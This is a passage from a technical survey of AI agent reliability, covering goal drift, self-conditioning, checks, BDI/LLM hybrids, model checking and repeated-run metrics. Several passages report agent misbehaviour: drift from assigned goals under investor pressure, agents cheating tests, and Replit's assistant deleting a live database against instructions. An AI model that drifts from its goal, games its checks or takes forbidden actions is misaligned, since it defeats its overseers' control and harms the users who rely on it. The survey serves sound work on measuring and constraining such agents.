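Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes already in an agent's context also raise its error rate. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first turn right, but when answering without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

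To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that either all were correct or a chosen share was wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

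In the simple formula, the first mistake ends the run, so it can't cause others. Self-conditioning matters when the agent repairs a mistake and continues with the record of it still in the context. The agent described earlier makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten. If its error rate doubles after the first mistake, even when it repairs that mistake, its chance of completing 200 steps falls from 82% to 74%.

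Models that reason before answering were an exception. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that earlier turns may affect the models less because the set-up removed the reasoning from those turns. They also found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, though an agent on a real task often has to do so.

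Reasoning also let models do more in one reply. When the researchers gave models many words at once, models such as DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't reliably add more than six, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176. But Zhao's models also reasoned and still did worse on the early steps of longer tasks. Reasoning therefore seems to remove one cause of rising error rates but not others.

### Three ways to lose a goal

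An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it is no longer pursuing the goal it was given. This is goal drift, and it can happen in at least three ways.

| Kind of drift | Example | What the robot would give as its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A summary leaves out the delivery, and the robot goes to its charger | None, or a different job |
| Reinterpreting | The robot decides that leaving the parcel outside room 12 counts as delivering it | Delivering the parcel, with a changed meaning |
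| Replacing the goal with a subgoal | The robot looks for an open corridor, finds one and keeps exploring | Finding open corridors |

The remedy depends on the kind of drift. Repeating the original request protects against forgetting, but a robot that has reinterpreted the request can read it again and see no conflict. A BDI interpreter usually prevents the third kind of drift, because the delivery stays on the intention stack beneath the subgoal.

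Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent managed the fund's shares with an instruction such as to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each step was one quarter of trading. The researchers sorted the shares into one group that suited the assigned goal and another that suited a competing goal, such as profit. They scored drift as

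drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. If that share was 80% in a run without pressure and 60% in the test, the drift was 0.2. Negative results counted as zero.

In one experiment, the agent received emails from dissatisfied investors and news of more successful competitors, none of which told it to change its goal. The drift scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent was simply told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was simply told to minimise emissions. Adding that the assigned goal was its only one, and that it should ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

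Some of this drift looks like reinterpretation of the instruction. A human manager given the same plain instruction might also think investors' wishes deserved some weight. The messages worked best when they presented the change as helpful, for example to pension funds, and less well when they made blunt demands.

A second experiment tested whether a subgoal could replace the goal. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the shares it had bought for profit. Without pressure from investors, Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost entirely shares that fit the original goal,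 but it kept more of its earlier shares as the profit phase got longer. It evidently hadn't forgotten the original goal, but it didn't undo what it had done for the subgoal.

At the end of the runs that combined the subgoal with pressure from investors, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal, and another model classified the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the original, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Other agents sometimes gave a mixture of the two goals.

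To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a filler message of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance between the instruction and the later decisions explains little of the drift. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of these replies, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The rise suggests that agents tend to imitate their own past behaviour, which resembles self-conditioning. But a high score could also mean that the agent copied the random text and failed to use its trading tools, without adopting another goal.

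These four models are old, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well in it. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), argues that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

### Checks during a run

The agent completes 82% of its 200-step runs only if something catches nine in ten of its mistakes. The simplest option is an automatic test. A coding agent can run a project's tests after each change, and the delivery robot can scan the sign on the door before handing over the parcel. A test doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it only covers the mistakes its author expected. An agent may also pass the test without doing the task. METR therefore uses software and language models to search successful runs for this kind of cheating, and has people review the suspicious ones.

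A verifier can judge results that no simple test covers. It helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. If two checks each catch 90% of mistakes independently, together they catch 99%, but if they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Sinha and colleagues found that telling a model to verify its own answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning, and that taking a majority vote among several answers only slightly increased the length of the tasks it could complete. In the planning experiments described earlier, a second copy of the model that saw the same history didn't help. A camera at the door of room 12 would give a verifier information that the robot doesn't have. But a verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will interrupt a 200-step run about four times.

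Checkpoints limit how much work a mistake can destroy. Suppose the harness divides the 200 steps into ten blocks of 20, saves the state before each block and tests the result after it. With p = 0.99, a block succeeds 82% of the time. If the agent can go back and try a failed block again, the chance of completing the run depends on the number of attempts allowed:

| Attempts allowed per block | Chance of completing the run |
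|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 94% |

Allowing three attempts adds at most about 22% to the number of steps on average. The calculation assumes that the test catches every mistake, that the harness can restore the earlier state, and that a new attempt is independent of the last. Independence is doubtful for the tasks that GPT-5 never solved in six attempts. Restoring the context along with the files also helps, since Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason.

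A limit on repeated steps catches agents that are stuck. The harness counts how often the agent repeats an action and gets the same result. After three repeats, for example, it prompts the agent to try a different approach or alerts a person. This would have stopped the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" long before it had spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Agents sometimes have good reason to wait, so they need a way to do so without triggering the limit, such as a command that pauses the run until a message arrives.

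Most of these checks would miss goal drift, because each individual action can succeed. In the investment simulation, every purchase of a polluting company's shares went through without an error. To detect the drift, a harness would have to add up the purchases and compare them with the original instruction. The comparison was easy in the simulation because the researchers had sorted the shares in advance. For the robot that leaves parcels outside doors, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a delivery.

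## BDI agents built with language models

A BDI interpreter stores goals but needs people to write its plans, while a ReAct agent can write plans but may not keep to them. Several research groups have therefore combined the two designs. Typically, the language model reads the situation, proposes goals and writes or selects plans, while a conventional program stores the beliefs and the current commitment and checks whether the task is complete. A robot that leaves parcels outside doors, for example, needs such a program, rather than its language model, to store what counts as a delivery.

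When a BDI program is combined with a language model, each is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored facts and rules explicitly. An expert system kept any new fact a user gave it, and a developer could trace every conclusion, but it failed on questions its rules didn't cover. A language model can attempt almost any question, but it loses a new fact once that fact leaves its context. In a combined design, the delivery robot's program would store the 14:40 closure and the model would work out what to do about it.

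### Which jobs researchers give to the model

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers and sorts them by the part of a BDI agent that machine learning takes over. Half of the papers use language models. In 81, the learned part represents beliefs, makes plans or does both. Only seven deal with belief revision, and none with option generation, the step that produces the goals an agent could adopt. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid these two steps because the steps need reliable results that a program can check.

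The survey defines BDI broadly enough to include ReAct, on the grounds that the text in ReAct's context can serve as beliefs. As a result, many of the 98 systems have no interpreter that makes an agent keep to its intentions.

Other combinations leave the interpreter unchanged. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe ChatBDI, which uses language models to translate between ordinary language and the messages that Jason agents exchange. With it, front-desk staff could write to a BDI robot in plain English, but the robot would still choose from plans that people wrote.

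### NatBDI: matching English plans to English beliefs

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, put a language model inside the interpreter. People write plans for their system, NatBDI, in a restricted form of English. One of the delivery robot's plans could look like this:

```
IF your task is to reach room 12
CONSIDERING the east corridor is closed
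    AND the west corridor is open
THEN:
    drive along the west corridor
```

Jason could use such a plan only if its belief base contained the exact terms in the precondition. NatBDI stores beliefs as sentences and uses a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. If the robot believes that a barrier blocks the east corridor, the model should conclude that the corridor is closed. With B for the set of beliefs and C for the plan's conditions, the plan applies if

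for every c in C, there is some b in B such that c follows from b

The model compares each condition with each belief separately, so two conditions and five beliefs require ten judgments, and it can miss a condition that follows only from two beliefs taken together. If no plan applies, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses one action at a time, for up to 50 turns.

NatBDI avoids contradictory beliefs by discarding all its old beliefs after each action and storing the sentences of the new observation. This works in the simulation ScienceWorld, where each observation describes the full current state. With this method, the delivery robot would lose its belief that the corridor is closed as soon as the next camera image arrived. Agiollo and Omicini list only seven papers on belief revision, including NatBDI, which shows how little work there is on the subject.

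Ichida and colleagues tested two ScienceWorld tasks with different numbers of plans. The table gives average scores out of 1.

| Task | No plans | About half the plans | All the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a non-living thing in a container | 0.66 | 0.84 (15 plans) | 0.98 (30 plans) |
| Melt a substance | 0.03 | 0.36 (7 plans) | 0.67 (13 plans) |

The baseline agent had no plans and relied entirely on the learned policy, so it was not a language-model agent. The plans were also very good, because Ichida and colleagues based them on step-by-step solutions from ScienceWorld's creators and used a search program to find nearly optimal routes between rooms. The results show that good instructions help a weak policy and that the inference model can usually pick the right plan, but they don't show whether a ReAct agent with the same 13 plans in its prompt would do worse. The melting scores also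 come from only nine versions of the task.

The agent scored much higher with more accurate inference models. On a standard test of natural language inference, three models scored 82.2%, 84.6% and 90.8%. Given all 13 melting plans, the agent scored 0.23, 0.33 and 0.67 with these models, respectively. A single wrong judgement by the model can lead the agent to choose the wrong plan or find none, and it then never reaches the later subgoals.

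### The Utah system

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent built at the University of Utah to avoid the need for hand-written plans. The agent writes its own plans and saves them for later questions. The paper's main example is a question from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. The question asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge, keeping up his record marathon pace, would need to cover the distance to the Moon at its closest. The expected answer is 17.

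The agent works in seven phases:

| Phase | Who does the work | What happens with the Kipchoge question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Model | Extracts general beliefs (the task involves a ratio), specific ones (round to the nearest 1,000 hours) and a goal |
| Formalise | Model | Turns the goal into an intention with a type, here retrieving values, dividing and rounding, and a test for completion |
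| Deliberate | Model | Looks for a suitable plan in the library and writes one if there is none |
| Execute | Program and model | The program starts each step when its inputs are ready, and the model carries it out |
| Verify | Mostly program | Checks whether each step produced the required belief |
| Satisfy | Mostly program | Checks whether a final answer exists |
| Review | Model | After every three intentions, decides which plans to keep, rewrite or delete |

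The plan for this question is a graph of five steps, each of which has to produce a named belief:

```
find the running pace   -> denominator ──┐

├──> divide -> raw_result
find the Moon's distance -> numerator ───┘         │

v
         final_answer <- answer <- rounded_result <- round
```

The program starts steps in the same way as LLMCompiler, but within each step the model runs a loop much like ReAct's, using web search, a command line and a file reader. The BDI structure contains several of these short loops and specifies what each must deliver.

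The prompts describe how the program will use the model's output, which Lawton and colleagues call architectural self-awareness. For example, they state that a program will check the completion test, so the model should write "`final_answer` is known" instead of "the task has been completed". The program can then check the test by looking for a belief named `final_answer`, without calling a model. About 90% of the step tests take this form. For others, a model either translates the test into a program in the logic language Prolog or judges it directly. If a check fails, the agent makes a new plan but keeps the beliefs it has gathered.

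The common form of the test takes little work because it checks only that a belief called `denominator` exists, not that its value is right. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and gave an answer of about 0.00036 hours (1.3 seconds), roughly the time light takes to reach the Moon.

Names such as `denominator` are meant to make plans reusable. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the Kipchoge plan could also work out how many days a snail would need to cross the Sahara. But the steps of their sample plan still mention Kipchoge and the Moon, so those steps would need rewriting for the snail. In their example, the model also gives the distance and the speed the same name, `target_entity`. When the program stores later beliefs, it replaces any existing belief that has the same name.

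### Five, six or seven correct answers

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 of GAIA's easiest questions, using the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Run | Saved plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, empty library | 0 | 5 (9.4%) |
| One attempt, stored library | 52 | 5 (9.4%) |
| Three rounds with feedback, first round | 0 | 6 (11.3%) |
| Three rounds with feedback, any round | 0 | 7 (13.2%) |

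The highest and lowest scores differ by two questions. For a score of five correct answers out of 53, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 20%, which includes every score in the table.

The conditions also differ, because the agent in the three-round run had up to three attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, a model revised the plan before the next round. The score counts a question as correct if any attempt succeeded. As in the LATS test, the agent learned whether its answers were right. Lawton and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that this correction works, but the second round added one correct answer, which a second attempt without feedback might also have added, and the third round added none.

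The stored library came from the three-round run on the same 53 questions, so the agent that used it had plans from earlier attempts at the questions it was answering, but it got no more of them right. Its answer to the Kipchoge question improved from 0.00036 to 16.95, which the exact-match scoring still marked wrong. The working was better, but the agent was reusing a plan on the question that produced it, so the result doesn't show that plans transfer to new questions.

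Lawton and colleagues report no results for a plain ReAct agent, although their test software can run different agents on the same questions. They cite a score of about 30% for early GPT-4 agents, but those agents used a different model from theirs. They argue that poor web searches and a tendency to ignore attached files lowered their BDI agent's accuracy, so its score doesn't measure the value of BDI. A ReAct agent with the same model and tools would face the same obstacles, so its score would have been a useful comparison.

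The added structure also caused some failures. Sometimes a step found a value but stored it under an unexpected name, so the check rejected it. In other runs, later steps waited indefinitely for a belief that an earlier step had stored under another name. A ReAct agent would have read the value in its context.

The system's commitments are also simpler than those of the older BDI agents. Each question produces one goal, so the agent never has to choose between goals. It keeps its intention until it finds an answer or reaches a limit on the number of cycles. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) reviewed 42 recent systems, including an earlier account of this kind of hybrid. They found none with a complete and portable set of rules for when to continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend or abandon an intention. They argue that a field labelled "task" is a BDI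 commitment only if the program records why the task is still active and what would end it.

### Comparisons with a plain loop

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the Utah study lacks. Its design takes two decisions away from the model that chooses actions. A second model, the Critic, can block an action before it runs, for instance because it breaks a task rule. A third, the Context Manager, decides whether the task is complete. It also rewrites a short list of established facts after every action, leaving out anything the acting model only inferred. The list resembles a belief base, but its accuracy depends on the language model that maintains it.

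Vohra and colleagues compared this with ReAct on 165 GAIA questions and 489 software bugs, with three attempts at each. The gains are in percentage points.

| Acting model | GAIA | Gain over ReAct | SWE-bench Verified | Gain over ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.4% | +6.5 | 44.0% | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | +4.2 | 54.1% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.6% | +1.0 | 65.6% | −0.3 |

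The structure helped stronger acting models less. The gain for Sonnet on GAIA and both differences for Opus could be due to chance. Part of Qwen's gain may come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which served as its Critic and Context Manager.

A weak checker can lower accuracy. When Haiku served as the Context Manager for Opus on GAIA, the score fell 3 to 5 points below ReAct's. Opus did better in that role, but it still rejected more than half of the final answers. Some of the rejected answers would have been correct only by luck. Among the GAIA attempts that DeReAct failed after a rejection, ReAct got 15.6% right, but only a fifth of those correct answers rested on evidence from the run. A stricter completion check can therefore lower a benchmark score and still suit a user who needs to avoid wrong guesses.

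Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, found larger gains with a system called PoS. It keeps a structured description of the world and two lists, one of things the agent still has to find out and one of things it still has to achieve. A checking module looks for contradictions whenever the agent updates its beliefs. PoS also calculates whether the agent is stuck, using its most recent steps:

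H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open requirements that have stayed open throughout those steps, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation comes back. PoS calculates H for each list and uses the lower value. If both corridors are closed and the delivery robot keeps driving between the two barriers, its goal stays open (P = 1) and it returns to the same places (R = 1), so H is 0. PoS then rules out the repeated move and requires an action that changes something relevant to the goal. This gives the program a condition for reconsidering, which the original ReAct loop lacks.

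PoS had the highest overall score on four sets of tasks with each of three models. On ALFWorld it beat its strongest rival by up to 22.68% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 60% to about 74%.

Better commitment doesn't guarantee success. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system in which a program manages all beliefs and commitments. The program accepts a claim about the world only if the model made a prediction before acting and the prediction came true. In one game, agents with the system's store of commitments never abandoned their plans, while agents without it were recorded as doing so at essentially every step measured. But the agents without the store were never given a plan. The program worked out in the background what the full system would have planned and counted every departure from it, so a high count was almost inevitable. None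 of the 52 runs, with or without the added structure, completed a level of any game.

### What would count as good evidence

A fair test would give both agents the same model, tools and questions, and change one part at a time. Two papers from 2026 show how to do this. *Belief-State Engine* compares an agent whose program calculates the probability of each possible situation with one whose model describes its beliefs in prose. Both agents have beliefs and use the same model, system prompts and sampling settings, so a difference in scores would come from the form of the beliefs. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* runs an unchanged model in ReAct and one other loop, and varies whether the agent can query a store of beliefs, test an action in advance, or do both.

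Researchers could test the Utah system by starting with plain ReAct and adding the belief store, the completion check and the plan library in turn. Lawton and colleagues propose several such tests, but none includes a plain loop. Researchers should test the library on questions that weren't used to create it, and give the ReAct agent as many attempts and tokens as the full system. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt, with no clear gain. The test also needs far more than 53 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, researchers would need about 700 questions for each agent, or usually fewer if both agents answer the same ones.

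Short research questions are also a poor test of commitment. A better test would interrupt the agent, change a fact halfway through, and make some goals impossible. Researchers could then check whether the delivery robot went back to the parcel after the urgent job, and whether it gave up when both corridors closed for good. They would have to check the actions as well as the result, because an agent can reach its goal by taking a forbidden action.

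Some of the case for combining the designs doesn't depend on higher scores. Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Hourglass*, argue that people need concepts such as beliefs and goals to understand, design and control agents, whatever technology the agents use. The Utah system partly meets this need, since an operator can read the stored pace and see which plan is running. But stored beliefs help with control only if they determine what the agent does. In the Utah system, the model chooses the plan, and the program ends the run as soon as any step's output contains a phrase that marks a final answer. Researchers can test whether a stored belief affects the agent's behavior by changing it, for example by changing which corridor is listed as closed, and seeing whether the robot takes the other route.

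## Predicting behaviour: proofs, tests and repeated runs

Changing a stored belief and seeing which corridor the robot takes shows what it did once. An operator relying on the robot may also ask whether it could ever hand a parcel to the wrong person, how often it will deliver on time, and whether it will do the same thing tomorrow given the same task. Only a proof can establish that something will never happen. Many runs give an estimate of how often it happens, and repeating one task shows how much the behaviour varies.

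An agent can be predictable in one of these ways but not in the others. If the robot chooses at random between two open corridors, nobody can predict which it will take, but an engineer may still be able to prove that it never sets off into a corridor it believes is closed. Behaviour can also be repeatable but wrong, as when a robot goes to the wrong floor on every run.

### Checking every run of a BDI program

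Model checking searches every state a program can reach to determine whether a property holds in all possible runs, whereas a test runs the program in one situation. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used model checking on agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose plans have the same form as AgentSpeak's. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks the agent's own code. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant work on checking AgentSpeak programs had to translate them into the input language of SPIN, a general-purpose checker.

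AJPF's properties combine the symbols □ (always) and ◇ (eventually) with operators for the agent's internal state. B means that the agent believes something, and A that it has just performed an action. I means that it has a goal and has chosen a plan for it. If the delivery robot's east plan pursues a goal called `use(east)`, a designer might want to prove

□(B closed(east) → ¬I use(east))

In words, whenever the robot believes the east corridor is closed, it doesn't intend to use that corridor. The robot traced earlier would fail this check, because it stored the closure message at 14:40 and drove on to the barrier. The checker would report that run as a counterexample. The designer could then add a plan that abandons the drive when the message arrives. The designer would also have to relax the property slightly, because the robot needs at least one cycle to drop the intention.

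The search works like this:

1. The checker runs the agent until something could happen in more than one way, such as a sensor reporting an obstacle or not.
2. It saves the state and follows one of the possibilities.
3. If the run breaks the property, the checker stops and reports it.
4. If the run ends or returns to a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to a saved state and tries the next possibility.
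5. When no possibilities remain, the property holds in every run.

In a conference keynote, Dennis gives the example of a robot that should stop if it believes there is an obstacle. Its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither. The checker has to try all four combinations, and it needs no information about which are likely. Some of the combinations a checker tries look absurd. In a test of a car's cruise control, for instance, Dennis and colleagues included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

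Their largest single-agent example controls a satellite that must take the middle position in a line. Each of its three thrusters has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the other if one breaks. The table shows three of the checks, which ran on a dual-core laptop. All three assume that the agent gets a route when it requests one, and the first two also assume that following the route works.

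| What can go wrong | What the checker proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster fails | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster can fail | The same, if switching fuel lines always works | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| All three can fail | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

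In the last check, the agent could receive eight pieces of information, which allowed up to 256 combinations each time it acted. The check of the stronger property in the middle row was too large to finish in a reasonable time when all three thrusters could fail.

The satellite program had already been through simulations and trials on physical test satellites. Model checking still found situations the program couldn't handle, such as a thruster that broke again after a successful repair, and the developers added plans for them.

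### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues don't try to prove that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). They prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens (□B¬bad), or that it never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. For the cruise control they proved

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The proof shows that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. It doesn't show that the distance is safe, which depends on the sensors and on a separate calculation from the two cars' positions and speeds. Other researchers had already proved that this calculation is sufficient to prevent collisions.

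An advantage of this limit is that assumptions about the outside world have to be stated as conditions instead of being buried in a simulation. In another example, a rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, Dennis and colleagues had to add the assumptions that its sensors and movements work and that the person stays still. Without the last condition, the person could move into a square the robot had already searched.

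The same holds when the visitor falsely tells the delivery robot that the west corridor has closed. If the robot believes the visitor and stays out of the corridor, it satisfies any property about avoiding closed corridors, but it may still deliver the parcel late.

Engineers still use the method. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) cites it as a reason to choose a BDI agent for executive decisions, and notes that AJPF runs before deployment and so doesn't slow the agent down.

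### More behaviours than anyone can test

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted how many different runs a tester would have to cover. They treat a BDI program as a tree, in which a goal needs one of its plans to succeed and a plan needs all of its actions and subgoals to succeed. Any action can fail. When a plan fails, the agent tries other plans for the same goal until one succeeds or none is left, as in JACK.

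Take a goal with two plans, A and B, each consisting of one action. It can succeed in four ways: A works, B works, A fails and then B works, or B fails and then A works. It can fail in two ways, because the agent can try the plans in either order. In general, if each of the two plans can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, then

ways for the goal to succeed = 2s + 2fs

ways for the goal to fail = 2f²

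Now suppose that two such goals are subgoals of a larger plan, which consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, the other subgoal and a final action. The plan succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. The number of ways it can fail depends on where it stops:

| Where the plan stops | Ways |
|---|---|
| First action | 1 |
| First subgoal | 2 |
| Second action, after the first subgoal succeeds in one of 4 ways | 4 |
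| Second subgoal | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Final action | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Total | 31 |

A goal with two plans of this size can therefore succeed in 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 ways and fail in 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways. The last row below adds one more level in the same way.

| Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Successful runs without retries | Successful runs with retries | Failed runs with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
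| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 trillion | 18.2 trillion |

An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths. Real BDI programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the runs of a business-process system with 57 goals at the carmaker Daimler. The system had 294,912 successful runs without retries and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with them, depending on how many actions they assumed each plan had.

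A million different tests would cover about one in six million of the successful runs in the 62-action program. Retries also make failed runs rare, and therefore hard to find by testing. In a larger tree, with three plans for each goal and three subgoals in each plan, if each action has a 5% chance of failing, the main goal fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% with them.

Covering every path is a stricter standard than a widely accepted one, which requires only that the tests take every branch at least once. Winikoff and Cranefield defend the stricter standard by arguing that an agent's history can affect whether a plan works, since a plan may work when the agent tries it first but not after another plan has failed halfway through.

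A proof can still be possible when an agent has a huge number of possible paths, because many paths can lead to the same state. Suppose a robot makes 30 trips, each time choosing between two corridors, and ends each trip in the same place with the same beliefs. There are about a billion possible sequences of choices, but a checker only has to examine the few states that occur within one trip. If the robot instead remembers every corridor it has taken, each sequence leaves it in a different state, and the checker no longer has just a few states to examine. A checker can also prove something about a subgoal once, for all the ways of carrying it out, and use the result wherever that subgoal appears. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checking could handle only quite small agent systems.

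### Why two ReAct runs differ

A ReAct agent has no plan library for a checker to search. A language model chooses its actions, and nobody can list every text the model might write. Predictions about the agent's behaviour therefore rest mostly on repeated runs, and the runs differ for several reasons.

The most obvious reason runs differ is sampling. At the barrier, the model might give a 90% probability to driving back and 10% to messaging the front desk. The temperature setting controls how often the system picks a less probable token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Even then, runs can differ. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding numbers in a different order slightly changes how the computer rounds them, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost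 equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one the system picks. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

The input can also change. The agent may handle one customer's "cancel my subscription" differently from another's "end my plan". A search engine may return different pages, or a message may arrive one step later. A BDI agent's input can change in these ways too. PRS also sometimes chose between plans at random, but a programmer can replace a random choice with a fixed order.

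Small differences between runs grow in a ReAct loop because each step becomes part of the context for the next. If one run searches for "west corridor" and another for "building map", they read different results and may never converge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, therefore records the position of the first token where two runs differ.

### Succeeding every time

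Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds with probability p each time, independently of the other attempts, then

pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, this is 0.43, so an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight attempts. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which here is above 99.99%. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can try several fixes and keep the one that works, but not when an agent handles a customer's refund once.

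The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 90%. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The second always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. A user who knows which tasks the second agent can't do can rely on it for the rest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of about two hours, described earlier, fell into three such groups of roughly equal size.

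Small errors in the estimated success rate, p, have large effects. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten test runs, which would suggest a success rate of 90% or more. Yet its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only 6%. Rare failures take far more runs to rule out. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without one, under conditions like those the agent will work in.

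*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing guide, recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. Testers should set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. They should also report each measure separately, including how many forbidden actions the agent attempted and how many the system blocked, because a combined score could hide a serious weakness.

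### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs of each task. They used the 165 research questions in GAIA, with a ReAct-style loop, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. For a task that the agent solves in a share p of its runs, the consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures whether the agent gets the same result each time, not whether it succeeds.

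Every model was only modestly consistent, and the newest ones weren't reliably more consistent across both tests. Over 24 months of model releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models solved more tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which matters to an auditor who has to check that one step always comes before another.

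The agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random in a fifth of cases. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many models' performance more, though the latest models generally handled it somewhat better. The researchers used only one harness for each test, so another harness might give different results.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on multi-stage data analysis and counted how often every decision was correct in all three attempts at a task. It labels each task "go", "divert" or "stop". GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either in all three attempts or in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task three times out of three, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on only 11.1% of them.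 These failures recurred across attempts, so running the agent again would seldom have helped.

### Rules that the harness enforces

A prompt can forbid an action, but the model may request it anyway. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Ordinary code in the harness can block a forbidden tool call whatever the model writes.

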